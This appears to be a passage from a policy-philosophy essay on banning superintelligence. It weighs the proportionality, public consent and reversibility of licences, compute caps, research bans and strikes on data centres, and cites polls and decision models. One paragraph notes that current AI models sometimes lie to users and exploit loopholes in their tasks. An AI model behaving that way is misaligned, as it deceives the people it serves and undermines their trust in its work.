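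Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* discusses the principle that constraints tend to give way when the stakes are high. According to a comment under *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, Mogensen doubts this principle because enormous total benefits may not add up to an equally enormous reason to act. Suppose that bombing a data centre would kill one technician and cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. This would save 80 million lives in expectation, but each person's risk of dying in an extinction would fall by only one percentage point, while the technician would certainly die. Someone who compares the claims of individuals may therefore oppose the bombing, but that position becomes hard to defend if the bombing would remove most of the risk.

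A common reply to the whole objection is that nobody knows beforehand which measure would save everyone, and that governments often exaggerate emergencies. This reply is weak against research bans, because one real extinction would be worse than a great many needless bans. It is much stronger against airstrikes on nuclear powers, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

Governments could also keep the rule and deal with the extreme case separately. The German judges did not decide whether criminal law would punish a minister who ordered the air force to shoot down the airliner anyway. An official convinced that nothing else would prevent extinction could break the law openly and stand trial afterwards. That would leave the decision to one person's judgement, with the dangers Locke and Kant described, but it would not give later officials a standing power to kill.

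### Four measures compared

The table gives the ratio for four measures, with extinction graded 4 and equal abstract weights. A ratio of 1 leaves the choice to the legislature.

| Measure | Severity | Danger not evidently false (1/4) | Danger plausible (1/2) | Evidence reliable (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with mandatory testing | Light (1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cap on training compute | Moderate (2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
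| Research ban | Moderate (2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Research ban, if serious | Serious (4) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Open airstrike | Serious (4) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle column fits the present evidence best. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and many leading researchers take the danger seriously. The danger is therefore more than conjecture, but nobody has shown that such behaviour leads to extinction.

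All four measures have a proper aim, since nothing matters more to a government than keeping its people alive. They differ on the other three steps.

A licence is suitable if its tests can detect at least some dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that regulators could recognise a safe superintelligence, but a test that catches only known dangers still helps. Voluntary promises would be milder but easier to break, so the licence also meets the necessity requirement. It places a light burden on large companies, and it meets the balancing requirement even if the claim of danger is only not evidently false.

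A cap on training compute is suitable only if enough countries adopt it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Necessity is harder to show for their proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, because developers have trained many larger models without disaster, and a higher cap might work almost as well. They answer that nobody knows where the danger begins. They add that if governments wait until someone has trained a dangerous model, they will have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive. This is a good argument for setting the cap below the danger point, but it does not show that the cap should be 10^24 FLOP.

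A research ban has a surprisingly good case on necessity. Scher and colleagues argue that better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on computation, so without a ban regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until they were monitoring home computers. An advance might also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so a ban would burden far fewer people than monitoring everyone's computers. The balancing test is a closer call. If the danger is plausible, a legislature may adopt the ban as long as the interference is moderate, which means the ban must be narrow and leave scientists other work.

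An airstrike is suitable only if it stops the project rather than driving it underground. Necessity would require trying milder pressure first, as Article XII does except in urgent cases. At the balancing stage, a strike that kills people needs reliable evidence just to reach a ratio of 1, and the possibility of war adds to the harm that must be justified. If the people inside are innocent, the German court's reasoning would forbid the strike whatever the ratio. A strike on an unoccupied building is easier to justify, but the attacker would still need legal authority before proportionality became relevant.

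### Is the MIRI draft agreement proportionate?

Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and they conclude that their measures are "proportionate to the risks". Most people would accept the first claim, which is about the aim. The second does not follow from it, because proportionality also depends on how far the measures would reduce the risk, what burdens they would impose, and whether milder ones would be enough.

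They support the first claim by pointing to the strict safeguards against lesser dangers, but governments have not always been so careful. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Governments still kept their nuclear weapons afterwards, and people lived with that danger, perhaps wrongly.

The comparison with the nuclear industry is better, though it supports licensing. American regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and they refuse a licence to an applicant who cannot show that a plant is safe. If an AI regulator demanded similar proof, no developer could supply it today, so the requirement would in effect ban the most powerful models until somebody could. This would be less restrictive than a fixed prohibition, because a company that solved the safety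 problem could go ahead. However, it would not stop other countries or restrict research on better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues have a solid case that the agreement is not needlessly harsh. They rejected destroying existing AI chips so that people could keep using current AI, even though destroying them would give other countries far more time to react if one broke the agreement. The exemption for applied research also limits the harm. They are less convincing on how long the pause should last. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want to prepare for one that could last decades in case alignment proves very hard. The shorter pause would better meet the necessity test if governments could be confident of renewing it.

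On the fourth step, they list the costs without weighing them against an expected reduction in risk. The costs include lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and a risk of authoritarian abuse. They answer that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. But the agreement's benefit depends on how well its enforcement would work, which they say is hard to predict.

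A rough calculation shows how much the missing figure matters. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would have prevented 2% of those deaths, and a ban delays this by 20 years, the delay leads to 24 million deaths, or 0.3% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the ban prevents more deaths in expectation than it causes if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. Someone who thinks the ban would reduce the risk from 10% to 5% should find it easy to support on these assumptions.

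A ban is hard to justify as proportionate for people who put the risk far lower. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. At 0.38%, a ban would have to remove most of the risk for its benefits to match its harms. The same forecasters turned out to have underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so their figure deserves less trust now than it did then.

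Other sceptics question the evidence rather than the number. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers rank AI above better-documented dangers such as climate change partly because nobody can yet rule out the stories in which AI kills everyone. They also remark that such stories concern a system nobody has built, but this has less force today than when they wrote in 2021, before AI systems could carry out long software projects by themselves. Rendall and colleagues quote the sceptic Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that many leading experts, a good number of them independent of the industry, have signed a public warning about extinction. The signatures show that the fear is not a fringe view, but they do not answer Fearon's question. A better answer is that people can define a chess program that beats every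 human even though they cannot predict its moves. They can define superintelligence the same way, by what it can do, but that definition does not tell them how likely it is to kill anyone.

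## Consent of the people affected

Consent requires that people who bear the consequences of a decision should have a say in it. This is separate from the proportionality test, which an official could apply without asking anyone who would live under the measure. Neither a measure against AI nor a decision to let development continue will win everyone's agreement, so the dispute is about who is entitled to a say and how much of a say is enough.

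### Who is entitled to a say

A vote cannot settle who may vote, because someone has to decide beforehand who takes part. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. But nobody knows whom a decision will affect until the voters have made it, and what they decide depends on who votes. Goodin therefore proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Taken literally, this would give nearly everyone on Earth a vote on almost every decision. He accepted that as an ideal, and suggested that outsiders who cannot get a vote may have a claim to compensation instead.

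The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it suits superintelligence well, even though a worldwide vote on a town's parking rules would make no sense. A training run in Texas could kill people in Nepal if it went badly, or cure their diseases if it went well.

Nozick had already given a reason to doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a say in it. In his example, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

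The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. It explains why the suitors have no vote, since the woman's choice gives them no orders, and it fits how most democracies work. But a company that trains a model in Texas gives no orders to anyone in Nepal, so under this principle Nepalis get no say in the project even if it might kill them. A treaty that threatened to bomb Nepali data centres would subject them to commands backed by force, so they would have a claim to a say in the treaty. The principle therefore requires wider consent for preventing the danger than for creating it. That is hard to accept, and a better rule would also give a say to people whom a decision puts at serious risk of death.

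Neither democratic legitimacy nor the rule of law helps people who cannot vote. Children make up about 30% of the world's population, though adults vote partly with them in mind. Future people pose a stranger problem, because the decision itself determines whether they will exist to object to it. If they do exist, they will live under whatever institutions a ban leaves behind. A proxy could speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales under a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies but cannot veto their decisions, and future generations cannot dismiss a commissioner who misjudges what they would want.

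### Two burdens that nobody agreed to

Critics accuse AI developers of gambling with other people's lives. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, make a version of this complaint that does not depend on the risk of extinction. They argue that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs any cognitive task at least as well as a typical person, would change everyone's life, yet a few people at a few companies are currently deciding whether to build it. A company's board cannot represent the public, and a company that invites public comment still controls the agenda. Lazar and Pascal therefore consider safety rules insufficient and want the public to decide first whether to build AGI at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose not to pursue.

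Inventors do not usually need a vote, though, and no electorate approved the printing press. Drivers also endanger strangers, and nobody could drive if it required permission from everyone put at risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people benefit from roads and legislators set the speed limits. AI development fits less well, because a few companies create the danger and take much of the profit, while people who never use a chatbot face the same risk of extinction as shareholders. Developers can answer that new medicines would benefit everyone. They may be right, but an expected benefit does not remove the need for consent, just as a surgeon who expects an operation to succeed still has to ask the patient.

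A ban also imposes burdens on people who never agreed to them. Someone dying of motor neurone disease might gladly accept a 5% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, and a ban takes away that chance. A long delay could mean millions of deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. A ban also coerces researchers, who go to prison if they ignore it. Its supporters can reply that nobody has a right to a cure that endangers everyone else. That is a fair answer to a patient who accepts the 5% figure, but a patient who puts the risk near zero will think the ban has denied them a cure without making anyone much safer.

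Asking each person individually cannot settle the matter, because a single refusal would block either course.

### Whether the status quo should win by default

When people cannot agree on whether to ban superintelligence, both sides can claim to be leaving things as they are. Supporters of a ban can argue that it would preserve a world without superintelligence, while opponents can argue that it would change the law, which allows companies to try to build it.

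Opponents of a ban can appeal to a presumption of liberty, the principle that people may act as they like unless the state has a good reason to stop them. John Stuart Mill held such a view, but he thought that an act was no longer a matter of liberty once it created a "definite risk of damage" to others. The two sides disagree about whether AI research creates such a risk.

Supporters of a ban can appeal to medical ethics, which allows a volunteer to refuse to join an experiment without giving a reason. But some of the people affected by AI want its development to go ahead, and under a ban the refusal of the others stops it for everyone.

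Bostrom and Ord devised a test in 2006 for people who favour the status quo out of habit. Anyone who opposes increasing something should say whether they would like to reduce it and, if not, explain why the present amount is best. Someone who wants to halt AI at today's level can reasonably answer that people have lived with today's models and survived, while nobody has tried much stronger ones. This is a reason for caution about untested systems, but it weakens somewhat each time a stronger model proves harmless, and it does not give either side a veto. Until legislatures act, the law favours developers, which is why Lazar and Pascal describe inaction as a choice that societies are already making passively.

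### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The call for a ban on superintelligence drew an unusually varied group of signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement's website has recorded 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. This range makes it hard to dismiss the fear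 of superintelligence as the concern of one political camp. But the signatures are weak evidence of worldwide consent, since the signatories are a tiny fraction of the world's population.

The second condition is valuable because it lets the public refuse a superintelligence even if every expert agrees that it would be safe, perhaps because people do not want machines to run their societies. The MIRI draft agreement has no provision this strong, since the members of its Executive Council can change the training limits without asking any electorate.

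But the statement requires buy-in only for lifting the prohibition, not for imposing it. Hardin (2026), announcing the initiative for the institute, cites a poll as evidence that superintelligence lacks public support, and so treats a lack of consent to development as sufficient reason for a ban. This reasoning holds only if development needs consent and prohibition does not. The statement also leaves open which public has to agree and how to measure its agreement. The choice of public could decide the result. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

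### What the polls show

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 63% said so, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The research centre AP-NORC got almost the same result when it surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. In that survey, 64% said "too quickly", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

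Support for stopping is harder to measure. Five surveys asked about it in different ways:

- Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gave respondents a short description of superhuman AI and asked whether anyone should develop it.
- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that favours regulation, made voters choose between pairs of policies.
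- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of development.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a poll by the consultancy Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything.
- The polling firm Data for Progress asked about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

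| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% would develop superhuman AI never or only once it is proven safe and controllable; 5% would develop it as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban beats no rules by 63% to 17%; mandatory standards beat a ban by 66% to 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% would slow down |
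| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | More than two thirds back a pause on advanced AI together with a ban on superintelligence |

Support for a ban ranges from about a fifth to more than two thirds, and much of the difference comes from the alternatives respondents were given. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 63% chose a temporary ban when the only other choice was no regulation, but only 21% wanted a ban on systems more powerful than today's when they could have mandatory safety standards instead. The same survey found that support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative included safeguards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

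Poll results can also mislead when they combine different positions or policies. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines 30% who say "never" and 34% who would allow superhuman AI after proof of safety. Data for Progress asked about a bill that includes both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so its result does not show how many voters would support the ban alone.

The polls give the most support to a conditional prohibition, which bars developers from going ahead until they prove that their system is safe. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, so 82% is probably too high, but the Future of Life Institute also found majority support with a differently worded question. If nobody can supply the proof, such a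 rule amounts to a ban, though voters who support it may not expect that. The polls provide much less evidence of support for a treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and none for bombing a foreign data centre.

Party divisions would also make a treaty difficult to ratify in the United States. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Ratification needs two thirds of the senators present, and therefore votes from both parties. But when Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

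### From opinion to mandate

The Future of Life Institute describes its survey results as "a clear mandate" for caution, but a survey cannot give anyone authority to act. Pollsters choose the questions and the sample, so most citizens have no chance to take part. Respondents may have first heard of superintelligence just before answering, and their answers have no consequences for them. No one can hold them or the pollster responsible if the policy goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that most Americans expect someone to develop superhuman AI, but their resignation to it should not count as consent.

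Polls are still useful evidence. A government that claimed public support for a policy that 58% of voters opposed would need to justify that claim.

#### Elections and referendums

Elections give every adult citizen an equal vote and let voters remove a government they regret choosing. They are an imprecise way to decide about AI, because voting for a candidate's position on superintelligence also means voting for their positions on taxes, abortion and everything else. Voters may also trust neither party on the issue. AP-NORC found that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do better and 21% the Republicans. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes an earlier Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate AI.

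A referendum lets voters decide a single question separately from other issues. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to open a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it never opened. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has extended several times. An electorate can therefore lawfully stop a technology, even after investors have spent heavily on it.

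Referendums also have weaknesses. In the Austrian vote, some people probably voted against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky rather than the reactor, because he had hinted that he would resign if he lost. A yes-or-no question on superintelligence would not let voters choose between a ban and strict standards, which the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests is the choice that matters most. A national vote also cannot give consent on behalf of foreigners.

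#### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery have time to question experts before making recommendations. Unlike respondents to a telephone poll, they can learn what a training cap is before they judge one. Being chosen by lottery also makes them harder to lobby than politicians who need campaign money.

The People's Panel on AI met in Britain during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public influence over technology, recruited 11 people of varied backgrounds, who attended public events around the summit, questioned speakers and discussed what they heard. They asked for a global body on AI that would include citizens and independent experts as well as governments, a larger role for citizens in British AI policy, and training for workers whose jobs AI would change. They did not call for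 a halt. A panel of 11 is too small to represent a country, and it had only a few days, but its members came to support international control without having to accept any particular estimate of the risk.

Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends in 2024 to discuss European AI policy, and in 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world deliberated on climate change. A similar global assembly on AI could give people in countries like Nepal at least some voice in a decision that the American and Chinese governments would otherwise make for them.

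A citizens' assembly has no authority of its own, because the other citizens did not choose its members. In 2020 a French convention of 150 people proposed 149 climate measures, and the government dropped or weakened many of them despite President Macron's promise to pass them on unfiltered. Ireland used a better arrangement for abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens studied the issue and recommended reform, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in 2018 two thirds of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum, which gave it the authority the assembly lacked. The Irish process took about a year and a half, which is a long time if a superintelligence is close, but shorter than most treaty negotiations.

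### Reasons that citizens can share

Majority support does not justify every use of force against the minority. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that citizens who disagree about religion and morality should still justify coercion by reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He applied this requirement, which he called public reason, at least to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A law that jails people for breaking the Sabbath fails this test if its only basis is scripture.

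Survival is clearly a public reason, but an estimate of the risk from AI may not be. Rawls allowed citizens to appeal to common sense and to the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial", and a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction is highly controversial. On a strict reading of Rawls, a legislature could not jail a researcher on the basis of that forecast.

The strict reading is too demanding, because governments would have to wait for scientists to agree before acting on any new danger. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher sympathetic to Rawls, offers a more workable rule. He distinguishes disagreements about basic premises from disagreements between people who share premises but draw different conclusions. Coercion can be legitimate in the second case, because the losers can see that the winners argued from values both sides hold. Most disputes about AI risk are of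 this second kind, since sceptics and supporters of a ban both want people to live but disagree about what a machine would do.

Gerald Gaus, another philosopher of public reason, was stricter. He thought a law had to be justifiable to every reasonable person from that person's own point of view, and that people should otherwise remain free to act. A single reasonable sceptic could then defeat the ban. But leaving development legal also involves coercion. When members of Stop AI chained OpenAI's door, police cut the chain and a court later jailed one of the protesters. If the state must justify its force to every reasonable person, it must do so to the jailed protester as well as to the researchers she tried to stop.

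A legislature could avoid relying on a disputed forecast by arguing that many qualified people think a superintelligence might kill everyone, that nobody has shown how to control one, and that anyone whose product might endanger others in this way should first show that it is safe. A sceptic can check the first two claims without accepting anyone's forecast, and the third is a principle people already apply to drugs and aircraft. How much proof to demand is then an ordinary political question that a vote can settle. The argument from astronomical numbers of future lives is a much weaker public reason, because it depends on a theory of the value of people who do not yet exist, which citizens can reasonably reject.

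### Whose values drive the warnings

Cremer and Kemp believe that such theories have shaped the study of existential risk from the start. They call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which includes transhumanism, the hope of moving beyond human biology. They cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Research in the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from technology billionaires. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk.

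Cremer and Kemp worry mainly that contested values will turn into policy without anyone noticing. Bostrom has suggested that if some future invention let individuals destroy civilisation, governments might need to watch everyone constantly. Each citizen might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials would monitor the recordings. Bostrom presents this as a response to a hypothetical danger, but Cremer and Kemp point out that some people will find the proposal appealing and others appalling, and ask who gets to recommend such measures and who gets to choose between them. Most people can agree that extinction is bad, but they disagree much more about which risks are worth taking for which kind of future.

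Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making these choices democratically. Humanity's future is a shared project, so excluding people from it needs a strong justification. Diverse groups often solve problems better than small groups of experts. Voters are also a safeguard, because they are unlikely to approve a plan that sacrifices many of them for a distant utopia. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to examine proposals for reducing risk, and ordinary citizens to approve them.

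Cremer and Kemp are nonetheless open to a ban. They complain that scholars in the field rarely ask how to stop a dangerous technology and prefer to steer it, and they think outright bans and moratoriums may be simpler than trying to slow some inventions while speeding up others. Their criticism therefore applies at least as well to companies racing to build a superintelligence in the belief that it will bring utopia.

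Concern about AI has spread well beyond a narrow group. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But this does not show that the public shares the field's priorities. More respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33%).

Their second reason is open to doubt. It relies on a formal result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page about groups of capable problem-solvers working under particular assumptions, and mathematicians have disputed how much that result proves. A varied assembly may well judge better than experts how much risk is worth taking, but it has no obvious advantage in predicting whether a training method will produce a deceptive model.

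Elected legislatures can fail to prevent harsh measures, as one of Cremer and Kemp's own examples shows. They cite the Patriot Act as a warning about emergency measures. The Act expanded American surveillance and detention powers 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and an elected Congress passed it, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. Frightened representatives can approve harsh laws quickly, so the time that assemblies take to deliberate is part of the protection they offer.

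#### Security in the name of humanity

Describing a problem as a matter of security can also take decisions about it away from the public. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) responds to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed making humanity's survival a goal of security policy, much as national survival already is. Sears drew on securitisation theory, according to which calling something a threat to survival moves it out of ordinary politics and makes exceptional measures seem legitimate.

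Hobson and Corry doubt that it is safe to extend this logic from the nation to the species. Humanity has no government, so whoever acts in its name also decides what its interests are. Powerful states have often used the words "humanity" and "civilisation" to justify violence against people they excluded from both. Measures against risks can also spread without an obvious end, because a risk is only a possibility of future harm, whereas a threat comes from an identifiable source. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

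Critics who object that such measures lack consent can easily point to the MIRI draft agreement, under which the United States and China would control a body that acts for everyone and could authorise force against countries with no seat on it. Existing rivalries would probably influence which projects the body judged dangerous.

Hobson and Corry raise this as a danger to examine and do not claim to have shown that it must happen. They credit Sears with making explicit what other scholars had left vague, and accept that he asks a real question about how to provide security when disasters cross borders. A defender of Sears could add that extinction by AI would affect people more equally than most disasters do. Rich countries can build sea walls against climate change, but they could not buy protection from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Treating AI as a national security issue is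 hardly safer, since it encourages each government to build a superintelligence before its rivals do.

The defence is sound as far as it concerns the danger, but the burdens of prevention would still fall unequally. The United States and China would remain at the head of the system, while other countries would have to give up hope of catching up. If the Council included elected seats for other regions, and using force required some of their votes, countries in those regions would have a say in how it defined humanity's interests. Washington and Beijing would have less control, which might make them less willing to join.

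## Reversibility and time limits

People who agree to a ban today may change their minds as they learn more about superintelligence, but their new view only helps if a government can still act on it. Reversibility matters most when the evidence for a measure is weak, because the measure is then more likely to be a mistake.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If the government might learn in the meantime how much the valley is worth, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only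 when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea as a correction for a common mistake. Analysts often replace an uncertain future with its average and compare the options as though nobody would learn anything before the next decision. This makes immediate development look better than it is. A hypothetical tax on development, equal to the quasi-option value, would remove the bias. The correction may be too small to change the decision, and Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

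The argument from reversibility seems to favour a ban on superintelligence, because nobody could recall one that had escaped human control. A ban that nobody ever lifted would also be irreversible, and it would deprive people of whatever a safe superintelligence could have given them.

### A worked model

Suppose a government can let developers build a superintelligence now, or ban it while researchers find out whether building it is safe.

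- Building now yields a benefit B with probability 1 − p and a loss L with probability p. Its expected value is (1 − p)B − pL.
- Waiting costs c and reveals whether building is safe. If it is unsafe, nobody builds. If it is safe, the government lifts the ban and people receive B, except that with probability q the ban is never lifted. The expected value of waiting is (1 − q)(1 − p)B − c.

Waiting is therefore better when

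pL > c + q(1 − p)B

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids. The right side is the loss that waiting causes plus the expected benefit that people lose if the ban becomes permanent.

Let B = 100, p = 0.1, c = 5 and q = 0.2. The right side is then 5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 23. The government should wait if L = 1,000, because the left side is 100, and build if L = 100, because the left side is 10. The answer changes at L = 230, where the two sides are equal.

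| Loss (L) | Build now | Wait and learn | Wait but learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 67 | 59 |
| 500 | 40 | 67 | 27 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 67 | −5 |

In the last column, the government waits, learns nothing and then takes whichever option looks better on average. At L = 500, learning raises the value of waiting from 27 to 67, so the quasi-option value is 40. A government that overlooked what it would learn would value waiting at only 27, compared with 40 for building, and would therefore build. Arrow and Fisher warned about this mistake.

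In the model, waiting is better at L = 1,000 even if the ban is certain to be permanent, because building now does more harm than good on average. Below L = 50, building is better even if the government is certain to lift the ban. For losses between 50 and 950, the answer depends on q. Time limits therefore matter most to people who are unsure whether superintelligence would be a disaster, because they have to estimate the risk of a permanent ban. People who are sure either way can largely ignore that risk.

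Counting future generations doesn't necessarily favour a ban. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a ban that lasted forever might qualify. If it were as bad as extinction, B would equal L, and c would be negligible in comparison. Waiting would then be better only if p > q(1 − p). With p = 0.1, the chance of a permanent ban would have to be below about 11%. But a ban would have to last millions of years to do that much damage, and no law or treaty has lasted nearly that long.

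#### What the model assumes about learning

In the model, people always learn the truth by waiting, even if nobody builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. For example, biologists can look for medicines in a forest's plants without clearing the forest. Under dependent learning, only development produces the information, as when an oil company must drill exploratory wells to find out whether a seabed holds oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, and how much depends on how large a first step people must take to learn anything.

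AI research involves both kinds of learning. Scientists can study existing models during a ban, but those models may reveal little about how a far more capable system would behave. Developers who say they need stronger models to learn how to make them safe are claiming that learning is dependent on development. The comparison with oil fails when the test is building a superintelligence, because that could itself kill everyone.

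Some developers hope that AI systems of roughly human ability will solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to do this quickly, that stronger ones would be more dangerous, and that people would struggle to know whether to trust either. These problems are a good reason not to depend on the plan, but they also make it harder to know when a ban has achieved its purpose, since people would have to judge a superintelligence without having seen one.

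Research can be useful even if it misses some dangers. At L = 500, waiting is better as long as researchers catch at least about a third of unsafe designs and raise no false alarms. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the ban. Waiting is worth less if a secret project might succeed in the meantime.

### Reversible in law, reversible in fact

A measure is reversible in law if some authority can end it, and reversible in fact if people can then recover most of what they lost. For example, a legislature can quickly repeal a research ban, but a scientist whose work it stopped for ten years cannot get those years back. The seven example measures differ in both kinds of reversibility.

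| Measure | Can an authority end it? | What may remain | Reversible in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with mandatory testing | Yes, by repeal | Delayed products, a few failed companies | Mostly |
| Chip registry | Yes, by repeal | Records, inspectors, remote controls on chips | Partly |
| Cap on training compute | Yes, by repeal or by changing the treaty | Lost years of benefits, pent-up demand for larger models | Mostly, if short |
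| Research ban | Yes, by repeal or by changing the treaty | Ended careers, lost skills, prison terms already served | Partly |
| Open airstrike | The attacker can stop | Deaths, or a war | Hardly |
| Covert sabotage | The saboteur can stop, but nobody else may know whom to ask | Damaged equipment, stray malware, mistrust | Partly |
| Private attack | Police can stop the attacker | Deaths and injuries, fear among staff | Hardly, if anyone is hurt |

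A licence is the easiest measure to undo, because a company can release a product late and still sell it. A chip registry may be harder to undo, because governments may find other uses for it. Article VII of the MIRI draft agreement lets inspectors rely on cameras, power readings and devices that could switch chips off remotely. A government that repealed the training limits could keep that equipment to watch or disable its critics' computers. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring officials to delete the records and remove the devices when the limits end.

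Lifting a cap on computation is itself risky, because companies that bought chips throughout a ten-year ban could all start enormous training runs on the day it ended. Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit chip production so that no country can stockpile chips and race ahead after leaving. Using that power or raising the cap in steps could make the end of the ban less sudden.

Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips so that people can go on using current AI. Keeping them also makes the halt easier to reverse. They estimate that if governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. People would face that delay even if the ban turned out to be unnecessary.

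Violence is the hardest measure to reverse. A government can compensate the owner of a bombed building, but it cannot compensate the dead or end a war by admitting that its intelligence was wrong. An attack on an empty building is easier to put right than one that kills people, provided the target does not retaliate.

### Whether emergency measures end

The chance q that a ban becomes permanent depends largely on how governments behave once they have extraordinary powers. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in American government, in which the state expands in each crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks in 1933, and the United States still uses it to maintain its embargo on Cuba.

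Budgets fit the pattern less well. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Higgs thought such figures don't measure the growth in officials' powers, and the 1917 law is evidence for his view. But governments also grew in countries that stayed out of the world wars, such as Sweden, so crises cannot fully explain this growth.

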